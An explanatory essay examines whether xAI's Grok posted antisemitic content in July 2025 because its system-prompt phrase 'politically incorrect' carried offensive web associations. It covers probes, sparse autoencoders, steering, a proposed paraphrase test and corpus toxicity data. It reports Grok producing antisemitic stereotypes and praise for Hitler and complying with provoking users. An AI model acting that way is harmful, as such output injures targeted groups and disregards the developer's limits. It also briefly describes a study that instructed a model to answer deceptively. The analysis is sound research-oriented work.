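# How Correlated Concepts in Language Models Can Cause an Instruction to Be Misread

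## How a language model takes in an instruction

In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, not to avoid "claims which are politically incorrect, as long as they are well substantiated". Within days Grok was posting antisemitic stereotypes and praise for Hitler, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*. Whether this instruction caused the posts is disputed. xAI blamed other lines in Grok's instructions, in an account that Willison (2025) reproduced on his weblog.

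Language models may misread some instructions because they learn from web text which words and ideas occur together. An instruction that uses "politically incorrect" to permit unpopular but well-supported claims might therefore also call up the offensive writing in which the phrase often appears. Judging this explanation takes some knowledge of what happens to an instruction inside a model and of the tools researchers use to study it.

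### Pretraining, post-training and the system prompt

A language model is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To produce a reply, the software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during two main stages of training.

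In pretraining, the first stage, an algorithm goes through a very large corpus and, at each position, adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Most of the corpus is usually web text. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which documents the training of a research model, describes a corpus of about 2.28 trillion tokens, mostly filtered web pages, with some mathematics, code and instruction-following examples. If two expressions often appear in the same kinds of passage, a model predicts better when it makes one more probable after the other. Training therefore pushes the model to do so, whether or not the two expressions mean the same thing.

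A pretrained model makes a poor assistant. For example, it may follow a question with more questions, since some web pages do. Developers therefore add a second stage, called post-training. They usually start by training the model on examples of requests and good replies. Often they then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring rule grades them, and an update makes the better ones more probable. Training on examples uses nearly the same arithmetic as pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), for instance, keeps the standard prediction objective but computes it only on the tokens of the reply. After reinforcement learning, the model still outputs token probabilities, but they are different. *ReMiT* (2026) compares two versions of a model and finds that the one trained with reinforcement learning assigns markedly more probability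 to words such as "First", "But" and "So".

Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for the open models Olmo 3, with 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, and SmolLM3, with 8 trillion and 37.5 billion. Both ratios are more than a hundred to one. Post-training has more influence than these ratios suggest, because it comes last and works directly on the behaviour that users see. But with so much less data, it is unlikely to revisit every association that pretraining put in place.

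The system prompt is where a developer's standing instructions go. It is text that the developer places before the conversation and that the model processes with every request. Write s for the system prompt, x for the user's message and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the reply. Then:

P(reply | s, x) = P(y₁ | s, x) × P(y₂ | s, x, y₁) × P(y₃ | s, x, y₁, y₂) × …

The instruction appears only to the right of the bar, along with the rest of the model's context. The computer does not execute it like a line of code. "Answer in French" works because training has made French words far more probable after that sentence. The wording of an instruction therefore matters as well as its meaning. Replacing one phrase in s with a synonym may change every factor in the product a little, even though the developer has asked for the same thing.

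Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, put this more bluntly to NPR, saying that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are "still just doing the statistical trick of predicting the next word". His second claim fairly describes a model's output, but it does not establish the first. To predict well what follows an instruction, a model has to track somehow what the instruction asks for. How precisely it does so is an empirical question, and some of the evidence has to come from examining the model's internals.

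### Activations, features and cosine similarity

A model consists of a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, typically several thousand, for each token in the text. This list is called an activation, and it can be treated as a point, or as a vector (an arrow from the origin), in a space with one dimension for each number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the model's main activation as a running sum of a vector for the token itself and whatever each layer has added so far. Some components of a layer transform the information at one position, while the attention components bring in information from other positions.

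An instruction affects the reply through the model's activations. When the model computes probabilities for the first word of its answer, the activation at that position can include contributions from every part of the system prompt. For Grok, these include contributions from both "politically incorrect" and "well substantiated", in proportions that depend on the model's weights.

Researchers describe an activation in terms of features, which are properties of the text that the model represents internally, such as being in French or being about chemistry. They usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction φ in the space of activations. An activation h is then roughly a weighted sum of such directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, and the product φ·h measures how strongly a feature is present. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.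 The success of simple linear methods in detecting and altering many properties supports it, but some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting parts of the space.

If features are directions, one can ask how far two of them agree. Cosine similarity answers this by dividing the product of two vectors by their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model had only two dimensions and represented politeness by the direction (1, 0) and formality by (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Adding five units of formality, which is (3, 4), to an activation of (2, 1) gives (5, 5). This raises formality by five, as intended, but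 it also raises politeness, the first coordinate, from 2 to 5. The unintended rise is 5 × 0.6, the amount of formality added times the cosine similarity. If formality had pointed along (0, 1) instead, politeness would have stayed at 2.

Real models probably store more features than they have dimensions, which would force some overlap of this kind. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.2 would be far more than chance produces, even though it looks negligible.

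### Probes: is the information there?

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To test whether a model registers sarcasm, for example, they would collect sentences labelled sarcastic or sincere, run each one through the model, and record the activation h at a chosen layer and token. They would then fit a direction w and an offset b so that w·h + b is high for sarcastic sentences and low for sincere ones, and test the probe on sentences they hadn't used for fitting. If accuracy is high, the activations contain information that distinguishes sarcasm, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

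Even that modest conclusion needs a control, because a flexible enough classifier can fit almost anything. Barez and colleagues recommend a baseline that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, which is to train a second probe on the same inputs with random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. If the difference is small, the first probe's accuracy may come from its own capacity to fit labels rather than from information in the language model.

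Even a highly accurate probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore the information, or the probe may be detecting something that often accompanies sarcasm, such as exclamation marks. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can delete it by subtracting from h its component along w, then let the computation continue and see whether the output changes. A change suggests that the model was relying on the information, provided that the deletion removed nothing else. If the output stays the same, the model may still use the information, since it could have relied on a second copy elsewhere.

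### Sparse autoencoders: what else is there?

A probe finds only what its designer went looking for. A sparse autoencoder works without labels. Researchers record a great many activations on ordinary text and train a small network to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. One half of the network turns the activation h into a long list of coefficients z₁, z₂, …, most of them zero. The other half rebuilds h as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the d's are the learned directions, or latents. In its standard form, training minimises

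|h − (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …)|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many latents at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The researchers then name a latent after looking at the passages in which it is most active.

A latent's name is an interpretation, and it can be wrong. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half the latents recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start. A broad latent can also fail to respond where it should because a narrower one has taken over part of its direction. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may stay at zero on "short" because a latent for "short" is active instead. The method also has no clear advantage when the property is specified in advance, since *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that latents do not consistently outperform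 simple linear baselines on probing tasks.

Concepts that tend to occur together are harder to separate. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that many different decompositions can achieve a similarly low score on the training objective. They also note that a variant of the method that learns from pairs of texts cannot recover sentiment and topic separately if the two always change together in those pairs. By the same reasoning, a latent labelled "politically incorrect" could be a blend of candour and abuse, which would not be apparent from the label.

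Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) combined probes and sparse autoencoders in *Decodability is Not Causality* to measure the gap between the information present in a model and the information it uses. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, factual statements to judge true or false, and instructed it to answer deceptively. They then ranked the 16,384 latents of an autoencoder twice, once by alignment with the direction of an existing truth probe and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each latent. The top 100 latents in each ranking had only 12 in common, though chance would have produced fewer than one.

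Removing latents that stood high in both rankings reversed 13% of the model's answers when the set had 16 latents and 27% when it had 54. Removing latents that only the probe weighted heavily reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. The gap between the shared and probe-only latents remained but shrank, to 12% against 8.5%, when Tiwari and colleagues derived the rankings from one half of the statements and tested them on the other. The probe-only latents therefore also had a noticeable effect. These results come from one model giving one-word answers. The autoencoder's reconstructions were also imperfect, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original activations, which left about a fifth of the signal, measured by squared length, unaccounted for.

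### Steering: does the direction change the output?

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or removing it, and watching the output. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, show how to obtain a direction for honesty. Researchers give the model some prompts that instruct it to be honest and others that instruct it to lie, record the activations, and take the difference between the two groups, which gives a vector v pointing from lying towards honesty. In the simplest method, they run the model on a new prompt, replace the activation h with h + αv at one layer, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses it.

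If answers become more honest as α grows, then v influences honesty in that model on those prompts. A probe cannot show this influence, and a direction that separates two kinds of text well may still not steer the model reliably. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on research with sparse autoencoders. Several agents found latents that separated two kinds of text almost perfectly, but very few of these latents gave reliable steering directions.

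Even a steering vector that works contains whatever else distinguished the two sets of prompts. If the prompts about lying were also ruder, v will include some courtesy as well as honesty, and steering with it will change both. The vector may fail on another model or another kind of prompt, and it does not explain any particular output. Joshi and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, separate three questions: whether A is associated with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether B would have been different on this occasion had A been different. Probing addresses the first and steering the second. In their example, an experiment may show that adding a certain direction makes a model refuse harmful requests more often without showing why the model complied with one specific request.

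Researchers easily confuse these questions. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method supported. The same confusion could arise with Grok. Somebody could push a model along a "politically incorrect" direction and get antisemitic text, but still not know whether that direction played any part in the posts of July 2025. Finding out would require changing the suspected part and running the same request again, using the model xAI was running at the time and the complete text it was given.

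## What it would mean for an instruction to be misread

A chatbot can post abuse under an instruction that permits only well-supported claims without having misread the instruction. The instruction may have been bad, the chatbot may have followed a different one instead, or users may have deliberately provoked the abuse. The claim that a phrase's associations caused the abuse is more specific and easier to test in parts.

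### The explanation in five premises

Applied to Grok, the explanation runs as follows:

1. In web text, the phrase "politically incorrect" occurs with offensive content more often than with careful dissent.
2. As a result, the model represents the phrase and offensive content by overlapping features.
3. The phrase activates the offensive associations even when the rest of the sentence excludes them.
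4. These features change the output, making it less accurate as well as more offensive.
5. This happened in Grok's posts of July 2025.

Researchers could settle premise 1 by sampling web passages that contain the phrase and having people label them. The premise is false if careful dissent is more common than abuse, but the argument might need only a weaker premise, that abuse is more common in these passages than in web text as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the passages are abusive and 30% are careful dissent, while 1% of all web text is abusive. The phrase would still make abuse ten times as likely, and training would push a model to learn that association.

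Premise 2 would be supported if the direction for the phrase had a higher cosine similarity to the direction for abuse than the direction for a neutral paraphrase did. If the two similarities are equal, the premise fails. Premises 3 and 4 could still be true in that case, because later layers can link two features whose directions do not overlap at all, so bad output alone is not enough to show that the directions overlap.

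Testing premise 3 requires measuring activations at the qualifier or where the reply begins. In most language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the activation at "politically incorrect" is the same whether or not a qualifier follows, and any correction has to appear later. If the features for abuse are no more active at those later positions than they would be after a neutral phrase, the premise is false.

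Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, tested something similar with single words. One prompt stated that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" and asked, using only that glossary, for a word related to "doctor". The right answer was "forest" and the tempting one was "hospital". A control prompt put a word with weak associations, such as "class", in place of "doctor". Wang scored each prompt by

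S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

and defined interference as the control's score minus the score with "doctor". Over many such items, average interference was positive in all 11 open models, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71. In other words, the familiar association typically cut the odds in favour of the right answer by a factor of about 4 to 15. That need not change the answer. In the "doctor" example, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct still gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital". Interference also tended to be smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions, and the largest model Wang tested had only about 9 billion parameters. An association can thus persist after the prompt has overruled it, and still be too weak to cause a misreading.

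Premise 4 predicts an off-target effect, a change in a property that the instruction was not meant to alter. Instructions about style can have such effects. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that a rule to hedge instead of stating facts directly caused a 26% "collapse" in the responses of both a Llama and a Qwen model. The paper attributes this to training, which had tied the models' factual knowledge to an assertive format. The corresponding test for Grok's instruction would be to remove the features for abuse and see whether replies become more accurate as well as more polite. If they become only more polite, the claim about accuracy fails.

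Premise 5 is about one event and could be false even if the first four are true. Testing it requires rerunning the original model with the original prompt, and xAI says it ran experiments of this kind. As Willison quotes them, the lines xAI blamed include one telling Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", but not the one permitting well-substantiated claims. Willison later noted that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, so outsiders can't be sure what the complete prompt was.

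### Literal meaning, connotation and intention

The logician Gottlob Frege held that "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night" express the same thought, although "cur" adds something to it. He called this addition colouring, which is now better known as connotation. In *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*, Sander (2019) argues that common usage ties "cur" to its unflattering picture of a dog, and that the many scholars who read Frege as saying that colouring consists of private mental images, different for each hearer, are mistaken.

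Language models also learn from common usage. A model that handled "dog" and "cur" identically would interpret text poorly, so picking up the connotation of "politically incorrect" is not itself an error. But in Sander's reconstruction of Frege's account, colouring is not part of what a speaker asserts. By analogy, the connotation of a phrase in an instruction should not widen what the instruction permits.

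Speakers also mean things they don't say. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." She means that she isn't going, though she doesn't say so. The philosopher H. P. Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature. Barb could have cancelled it by adding that she might be able to leave early. Similarly, a developer who tells a chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims might seem to be inviting abuse, but can cancel that implicature by adding a clause.

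Here, a model misreads an instruction when the wording leads it to produce something that a competent reader of the whole text would not consider requested or allowed. This definition does not require the model to understand anything, because it only compares the words' effect on the model's output with what a competent reader would take them to mean.

### Four things that resemble misreading

Ambiguity is the problem most similar to this kind of misreading. *Kripke on Donnellan* gives the philosopher Saul Kripke's example "The cops are inside the bank", which is ambiguous because "bank" has two meanings. "Politically incorrect" arguably has two as well: contrary to a prevailing orthodoxy, and insulting to some group. A reader who picks the sense the author did not intend has still picked something the words can mean. The author can fix this by adding a definition, for instance that "politically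 incorrect" here means contrary to majority opinion. Ambiguity is the better explanation if the abuse then stops, but association becomes more likely if it continues, as the interference did in Wang's experiment.

A model may also read a bad instruction correctly. If the prompt had told Grok to insult minorities, insults would have shown that Grok read it correctly. No instruction that explicit is on record, but Fortune (2025) reported that the new prompt also told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". A model that followed this rule faithfully might discount the reporting that refutes a conspiracy theory and then treat the theory as well substantiated. The error would come from a bad rule about evidence, and rewording "politically incorrect" would not fix it.

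A model can also read an instruction correctly but not carry it out because other instructions outweigh it. xAI gave roughly this explanation for Grok's behavior, saying that lines telling it to match the tone of a post and keep its reply engaging led it to set aside its "core values". *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that models have trouble satisfying several demands together. On one of its tasks, which forbids the use of a certain letter, GPT-5.2 failed 493 times, but in 443 of these failures it had pointed out that the task was infeasible and used the letter in its explanation. A checker looking only for the letter would have counted these as failures to follow the instruction, although the model had evidently registered what it asked for. Researchers can test for outweighing by removing the competing instruction and seeing whether the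 model then follows the neglected one.

Users can also provoke abusive replies on purpose. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that one user asked Grok which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, said afterwards that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". If the same messages draw the same replies after the developer deletes the phrase that gives permission, the phrase was not needed. If they draw abuse only while the phrase is present, both the provocation and the misreading contributed.

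### Whether the model read the phrase correctly

The strongest objection to this explanation is that there was no misreading. On this view, usage determines what a phrase means, so if people mostly use "politically incorrect" to announce or excuse offensive talk, a model that responds with offensive talk has read the instruction correctly. An author who wanted unpopular but careful claims chose the wrong words. Sander's point about common usage seems to support this objection, since it makes a phrase's connotation as public as its literal meaning.

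Even if one grants that "politically incorrect" claims are mostly offensive ones, the instruction permits them only "as long as they are well substantiated." An invented slander against Jewish people is not well substantiated, so the instruction does not permit it, whatever "politically incorrect" means. A competent reader would apply this condition and would not take the instruction as a hint that unsupported abuse is welcome.

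This reply works against false claims but less well against offensive ones. The qualifier restricts what a claim can be based on but not its tone, so a true statistic stated with contempt would satisfy it. Much of the objection about tone therefore still holds, and the author could have avoided the phrase without losing anything. Premise 4 mentions accuracy because unsupported assertions are a clearer sign of misreading than an offensive tone.

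Actual readers don't always apply such a condition either. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for "things that are politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke exposure isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Some people may have ignored the condition, and others may have believed what they posted. If exchanges like this are common online, a model could learn to associate "politically incorrect but true" with false claims. This is speculation, but it could be tested by checking whether adding the qualifier raises the rate of false claims.

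### The paraphrase test

A paraphrase test compares outputs under two instructions that ask for the same thing in words with different associations. This isolates connotation, which depends on the particular words used. An implicature, as Grice also noticed, usually survives rewording because it depends on the content of what the speaker says. Barb could have said "My shift doesn't end until midnight" and still have turned down the party.

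A test of Grok's instruction would also vary the qualifier, giving a two-by-two design. The loaded version permits "claims which are politically incorrect" and the neutral version "claims which go against prevailing opinion". Each appears with and without "as long as they are well substantiated". The rest of the prompt stays fixed, and every version is tested on the same several hundred user messages about contested subjects. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) uses similar logic to study how the model Gemma 4 chooses between two conflicting documents. It keeps the disagreement fixed while changing either a document's label from "Document A" to "Official Guideline" or its wording from neutral to loaded.

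The outcome is the percentage of replies that contain an unsupported derogatory claim about a group. All the rates below are invented, and each column shows what one explanation would predict. The last row is a control with the whole permission deleted.

| Instruction | Association | Dropped qualifier | Qualifier applied | Cause elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded, with qualifier | 16% | 12% | 3% | 12% |
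| Loaded, without qualifier | 20% | 12% | 14% | 12% |
| Neutral, with qualifier | 3% | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| Neutral, without qualifier | 7% | 12% | 7% | 12% |
| No permission at all | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Under association, the loaded phrase adds 13 points to the rate of bad replies even with the qualifier in place. The model still takes the qualifier into account, which lowers the rate by four points under either wording. But those four points are more than half of the bad replies under the neutral wording and only a fifth under the loaded one, so a researcher could also conclude that the phrase weakens the qualifier. Researchers should therefore choose whether to compare absolute or proportional changes before they see the results.

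If the model instead drops the qualifier, any permission to make unpopular claims raises the rate from 2% to 12%, regardless of wording, and the condition has no effect. *Test, then Route* (2026) suggests that this could happen in more than one way. It studies rules of the form "if P then A, otherwise B" and finds that models test P separately from choosing an action. By extension, a model might never check whether a claim is well substantiated, or it might check and fail to act on the answer. However, Grok's condition was a subordinate clause in a long prompt, and a model may not treat it like an explicit rule.

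The last two columns show neither fault. When the model applies the qualifier, the loaded phrase alone doubles the rate, but adding the qualifier lowers it to 3% for both wordings. The model has picked up the connotation and let the rest of the sentence cancel it, as a competent reader would. When the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in other instructions or in the users' messages, the rate is 12% even without the permission. The four main cells are the same in this case as for a dropped qualifier, so only the control row distinguishes the two.

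Real results would probably be messier. If the rate were 20% under the loaded wording with or without the qualifier, but 3% with it and 7% without it under the neutral wording, the qualifier would be working only beside a neutral phrase. That would be consistent with an association strong enough to override the qualifier, but researchers would have to examine the model's activations to see how it did so.

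The test also works only if the two wordings make the same request. "Against prevailing opinion" may be broader than "politically incorrect", since it covers unpopular views about physics. One check is to give competent readers a list of claims and ask which ones each instruction permits. If their answers differ between the two instructions, the paraphrase has changed the request. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a model to reword 285 prompts and kept 262 after screening for equivalence, preserved constraints, natural English and a substantive change of wording. It found no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour of the four models tested.

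Other models and tasks are much less stable. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how far models depart from the familiar when they describe imaginary creatures. Mistral Large 4, the most sensitive model, averaged 5.16 under the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 under five harmless rewordings. *AfriSyCo* (2026), which measures how far an assertive framing sways a model's answers, found an average effect of 42.5 percentage points with one family of prompts and 20.1 with another. In one Twi-language test, rewording cut the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose the target answer from 70.8% to 4.2%. Comparing only two phrases therefore proves little. A rate of 16% under the loaded phrase would stand out if five neutral paraphrases of Grok's instruction gave rates between 2% and 5%, but not if they ranged from 2% to 15%.

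Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, tried the wording half of such a design on teams of language models. They described each team member in its system prompt as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and so on. In Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Grok-3, disagreements rose from at most 2% of the classified communication to between 45% and 51%. Teams also did worse at bargaining and, with most models, at open-ended research. A comparison with a neutral paraphrase indicated that the loaded adjectives had amplified the damage. The effect that remained with the paraphrase varied by model. Some of the difference between the two wordings may arise because the paraphrase made a milder request, since it is hard to find a neutral word for "selfish" that is equally strong.

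## What "politically incorrect" goes with in web text

Swapping one phrase for another can change a model's output only if the model has learned to treat the two differently. The explanation of Grok's posts therefore starts with the claim that offensive writing is common around the words "politically incorrect" in web text.

Some people use the phrase "politically incorrect" without hostility. Since the late 1980s, "politically correct" has described language and policies meant to avoid offending or excluding groups such as ethnic minorities, women and disabled people. In public debate it is mostly a criticism, implying that these efforts have gone too far, so people could call themselves "politically incorrect" as a boast. The comedian Bill Maher hosted an American talk show called *Politically Incorrect* from 1993 to 2002.

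Speakers also use the phrase as a disclaimer, saying "This may be politically incorrect, but" to warn listeners that an offensive remark is coming and to suggest that any objection to it is mere convention. "Politically incorrect jokes" are usually jokes about ethnicity, sex or disability. Others use the phrase for factual claims that they think people avoid for fear of offending, as Musk did when he asked X users for examples.

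These uses often occur together. The German-language blog *Politically Incorrect*, which Stefan Herre founded in 2004, claims to report news that the mainstream media ignore out of political correctness, and much of what it publishes is hostile to Muslims. Training on such pages would expose a model to the promise of suppressed facts and the hostility together.

### Measuring the association

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

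PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Let a mean that a document contains "politically incorrect" and b that it is hostile to some group. If a and b are unrelated, P(a, b) equals P(a) × P(b), so the ratio of the first to the second is 1 and the PMI is 0. Each additional bit of PMI doubles the ratio, and a negative PMI means that a and b occur together less often than chance would predict.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one document in 100,000 contains the phrase, that 2% of all documents are hostile, and that 20% of documents with the phrase are hostile. Then P(a, b) is 0.00001 × 0.20 = 0.000002. If the phrase and hostility were independent, it would be 0.00001 × 0.02 = 0.0000002. The ratio is 10, and log₂(10) is about 3.3 bits. The phrase's frequency cancels out of the ratio, so the result depends only on the two percentages.

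A positive PMI would support only the weaker form of premise 1, that hostile text is more common around the phrase than elsewhere. If careful dissent made up 5% of all documents and 40% of those with the phrase, its PMI would be 3 bits. That is slightly below the figure for hostility, even though careful dissent would be twice as common as hostility around the phrase.

The difference in PMI between the loaded phrase and a neutral one is more useful to someone writing an instruction. If 5% of documents containing "unpopular" were hostile, its PMI would be 1.3 bits, two bits less than for "politically incorrect". Hostile text would then be four times as common in documents containing "politically incorrect" as in those containing "unpopular".

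Without real counts for the formula, the evidence for premise 1 is indirect: a forum named after the phrase, audits of web corpora, and the way pretrained models continue similar wording.

### The "Politically Incorrect" board

4chan, an anonymous message board that opened in 2003, calls its political section "Politically Incorrect", or /pol/ for short. Users don't need accounts, and volunteers do little moderation. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes /pol/ as a "containment board", where users can post distasteful material without disturbing the rest of the site. Its dataset contains almost 3.4 million threads and 134.5 million posts from June 2016 to November 2019.

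They scored the posts with Google's Perspective API, a classifier that estimates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful. About 37% of posts scored above 0.5. On a stricter measure that allows more for friendly swearing, 27% did. An antisemitic slur was among the leading words of the board's main topics in every year of the data. "Jews" appeared in 963,398 posts, more than "America" or "Europe".

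Ordinary web text scores much lower. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) applied the same classifier to the training corpus of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and to an open replica of that corpus. Both consist of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The share of documents scoring at least 0.5 was 4.3% in the original and 2.1% in the replica, so the rate on /pol/ was roughly nine to eighteen times as high. The comparison is rough because the /pol/ figure is for short posts and the others are for whole documents. Gehman and colleagues also warn that such classifiers rely heavily on swearwords and slurs, and overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities. On /pol/, they could also miss coded hostility that contains no obvious slur.

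A more serious limitation is that these figures describe a forum called "Politically Incorrect", not documents that contain the phrase. A model learns nothing about the phrase from a post full of slurs unless both appear in the same document. That can happen when an archive prints the board's title above a thread, or when somebody writes about the board. The dataset shows that a large and often antisemitic community uses a board with this name, but not how people elsewhere use the phrase.

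### What filtering removes

Developers usually filter web text before training on it, which might remove the association. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) divides most toxicity filters into three kinds. Some drop pages from listed web addresses, as the filters for the open corpus FineWeb and Meta's Llama 3 did. Others drop every page containing a listed word, as the filter for C4, another widely used corpus, did. The third kind uses a classifier. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes a version that scores each document with the Perspective API and discards those that score above a threshold.

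The phrase is neither a slur nor an obscenity, so these filters are unlikely to catch it. Blocking 4chan's address would remove the board but leave the articles about it. A word list would delete a news report that quotes a slur but keep a politely worded essay arguing that some group is inferior. A classifier might catch that essay, but it may also wrongly flag text that only reports abuse.

OpenAI excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities when it built GPT-2's corpus, but the share of toxic text was still about twice that of the open replica. Gehman and colleagues matched documents across the two corpora and found at least 40,000 that users had shared on The_Donald, a forum to which Reddit later restricted access, and 4,000 from WhiteRights, which Reddit banned.

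Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, compared filtered and unfiltered text more directly. They used GPT-4o to label a million pages each from C4, FineWeb and Common Crawl, the largely unfiltered web archive from which the other two derive. Their labels distinguish pages that promote a harm from pages that only discuss it. For hate and violence, the shares were:

| Corpus | Promotes it | Only discusses it |
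|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% |

The share of pages promoting hate is no smaller in the filtered corpora than in the raw archive, and discussion of hate is more common. Mendu and colleagues attribute part of this to quality filters, which remove shopping pages and so raise the proportion of news. They labelled 2.1% of C4 as toxic across all the kinds of harm they studied. But Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, treat C4 as almost free of toxic text in experiments that add 4chan posts to pretraining.

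The labels for hate are less reliable than they may appear in the table. On a test set of 491 pages that experts had also labelled, GPT-4o found only 61% of the pages that promoted hate or violence, and 27% of the pages it flagged were false alarms. Mendu and colleagues trace these errors to pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it.

News reports and forum replies could also preserve the association between "politically incorrect" and bigotry in a filtered corpus. An article about antisemitic memes on 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board puts the phrase close to the word "antisemitic", and a forum reply may quote an abusive post to condemn it. Pretraining teaches a model to predict quoted words as well as the writer's own. But the model can also learn from the surrounding text, where a reporter's introduction may make condemnation more likely than further abuse. News coverage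 might therefore connect the phrase more strongly with bigotry as a subject than with the way bigots write.

The audit does not count individual phrases, but it does show that the weaker form of premise 1 can hold even if few pages containing "politically incorrect" promote hate. If 0.3% of all pages promote hate, a share of 3% among pages containing the phrase would give a PMI of 3.3 bits, the same as in the invented example. People often use the phrase to introduce offensive jokes and remarks, so it would be surprising if the share were no higher than in web text generally. The stronger form, that offensive uses outnumber careful dissent, is much less certain.

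### How base models continue similar wording

A base model has been through pretraining but not post-training, so how it continues a sentence gives another indication of what the pretraining text contained. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave three base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family the opening "I'm sick of all the politically correct". All three produced the word "crap" almost immediately. Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier that also scores from 0 to 1, gave the continuations 0.983 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.955 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.973 for the 14-billion-parameter model.

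Duan and colleagues then edited the models with a method they call GLOSS in the main text and GLOSE in the appendix. They run 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through a model and record the outputs of its feed-forward networks, the components that transform information at a single position. At each layer, they find the main directions along which the paired outputs differ. They then check which words each direction makes more probable and keep those directions whose top words overlap most with a list of bad words. Finally, they combine the directions they have kept into a small perpendicular set v₁, v₂, … and change the output weights W of the feed-forward networks, in a chosen range of layers, to

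W′ = (I − v₁v₁ᵀ − v₂v₂ᵀ − …) W

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. After this edit, those networks can no longer write anything along the chosen directions. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the method removes 8 directions out of 4,096.

After the edit, the scores for the same prompt fell to 0.001, 0.091 and 0.001. Across 1,199 prompts known to draw out toxic text, the average score of the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.452 to 0.253, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.462. The removed directions contribute to toxic output, but the words they promote most strongly are mainly profanities and sexual terms, as expected, since they were selected with a list of bad words.

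The individual continuations suggest that swearing accounts for much of the difference. Before the edit, the 8-billion-parameter model produced a complaint about people who think they are better than everyone else. After the edit, it produced one about people so afraid of giving offence that they can't say what they mean. Both are irritable, and neither insults an ethnic or religious group. The second is closer to a standard attack on political correctness, but it scored 0.091 while the first scored 0.955, probably because only the first contained the word "crap".

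The smallest model's unedited continuation is more informative. It complains about "I'm not racist, but", "I'm not sexist, but" and "I'm not homophobic, but", disclaimers that often precede an offensive remark. The prompt did not mention race, sex or homosexuality, so the model evidently learned to connect "politically correct" with arguments about prejudice. However, the text disparages the disclaimers, not the groups they refer to.

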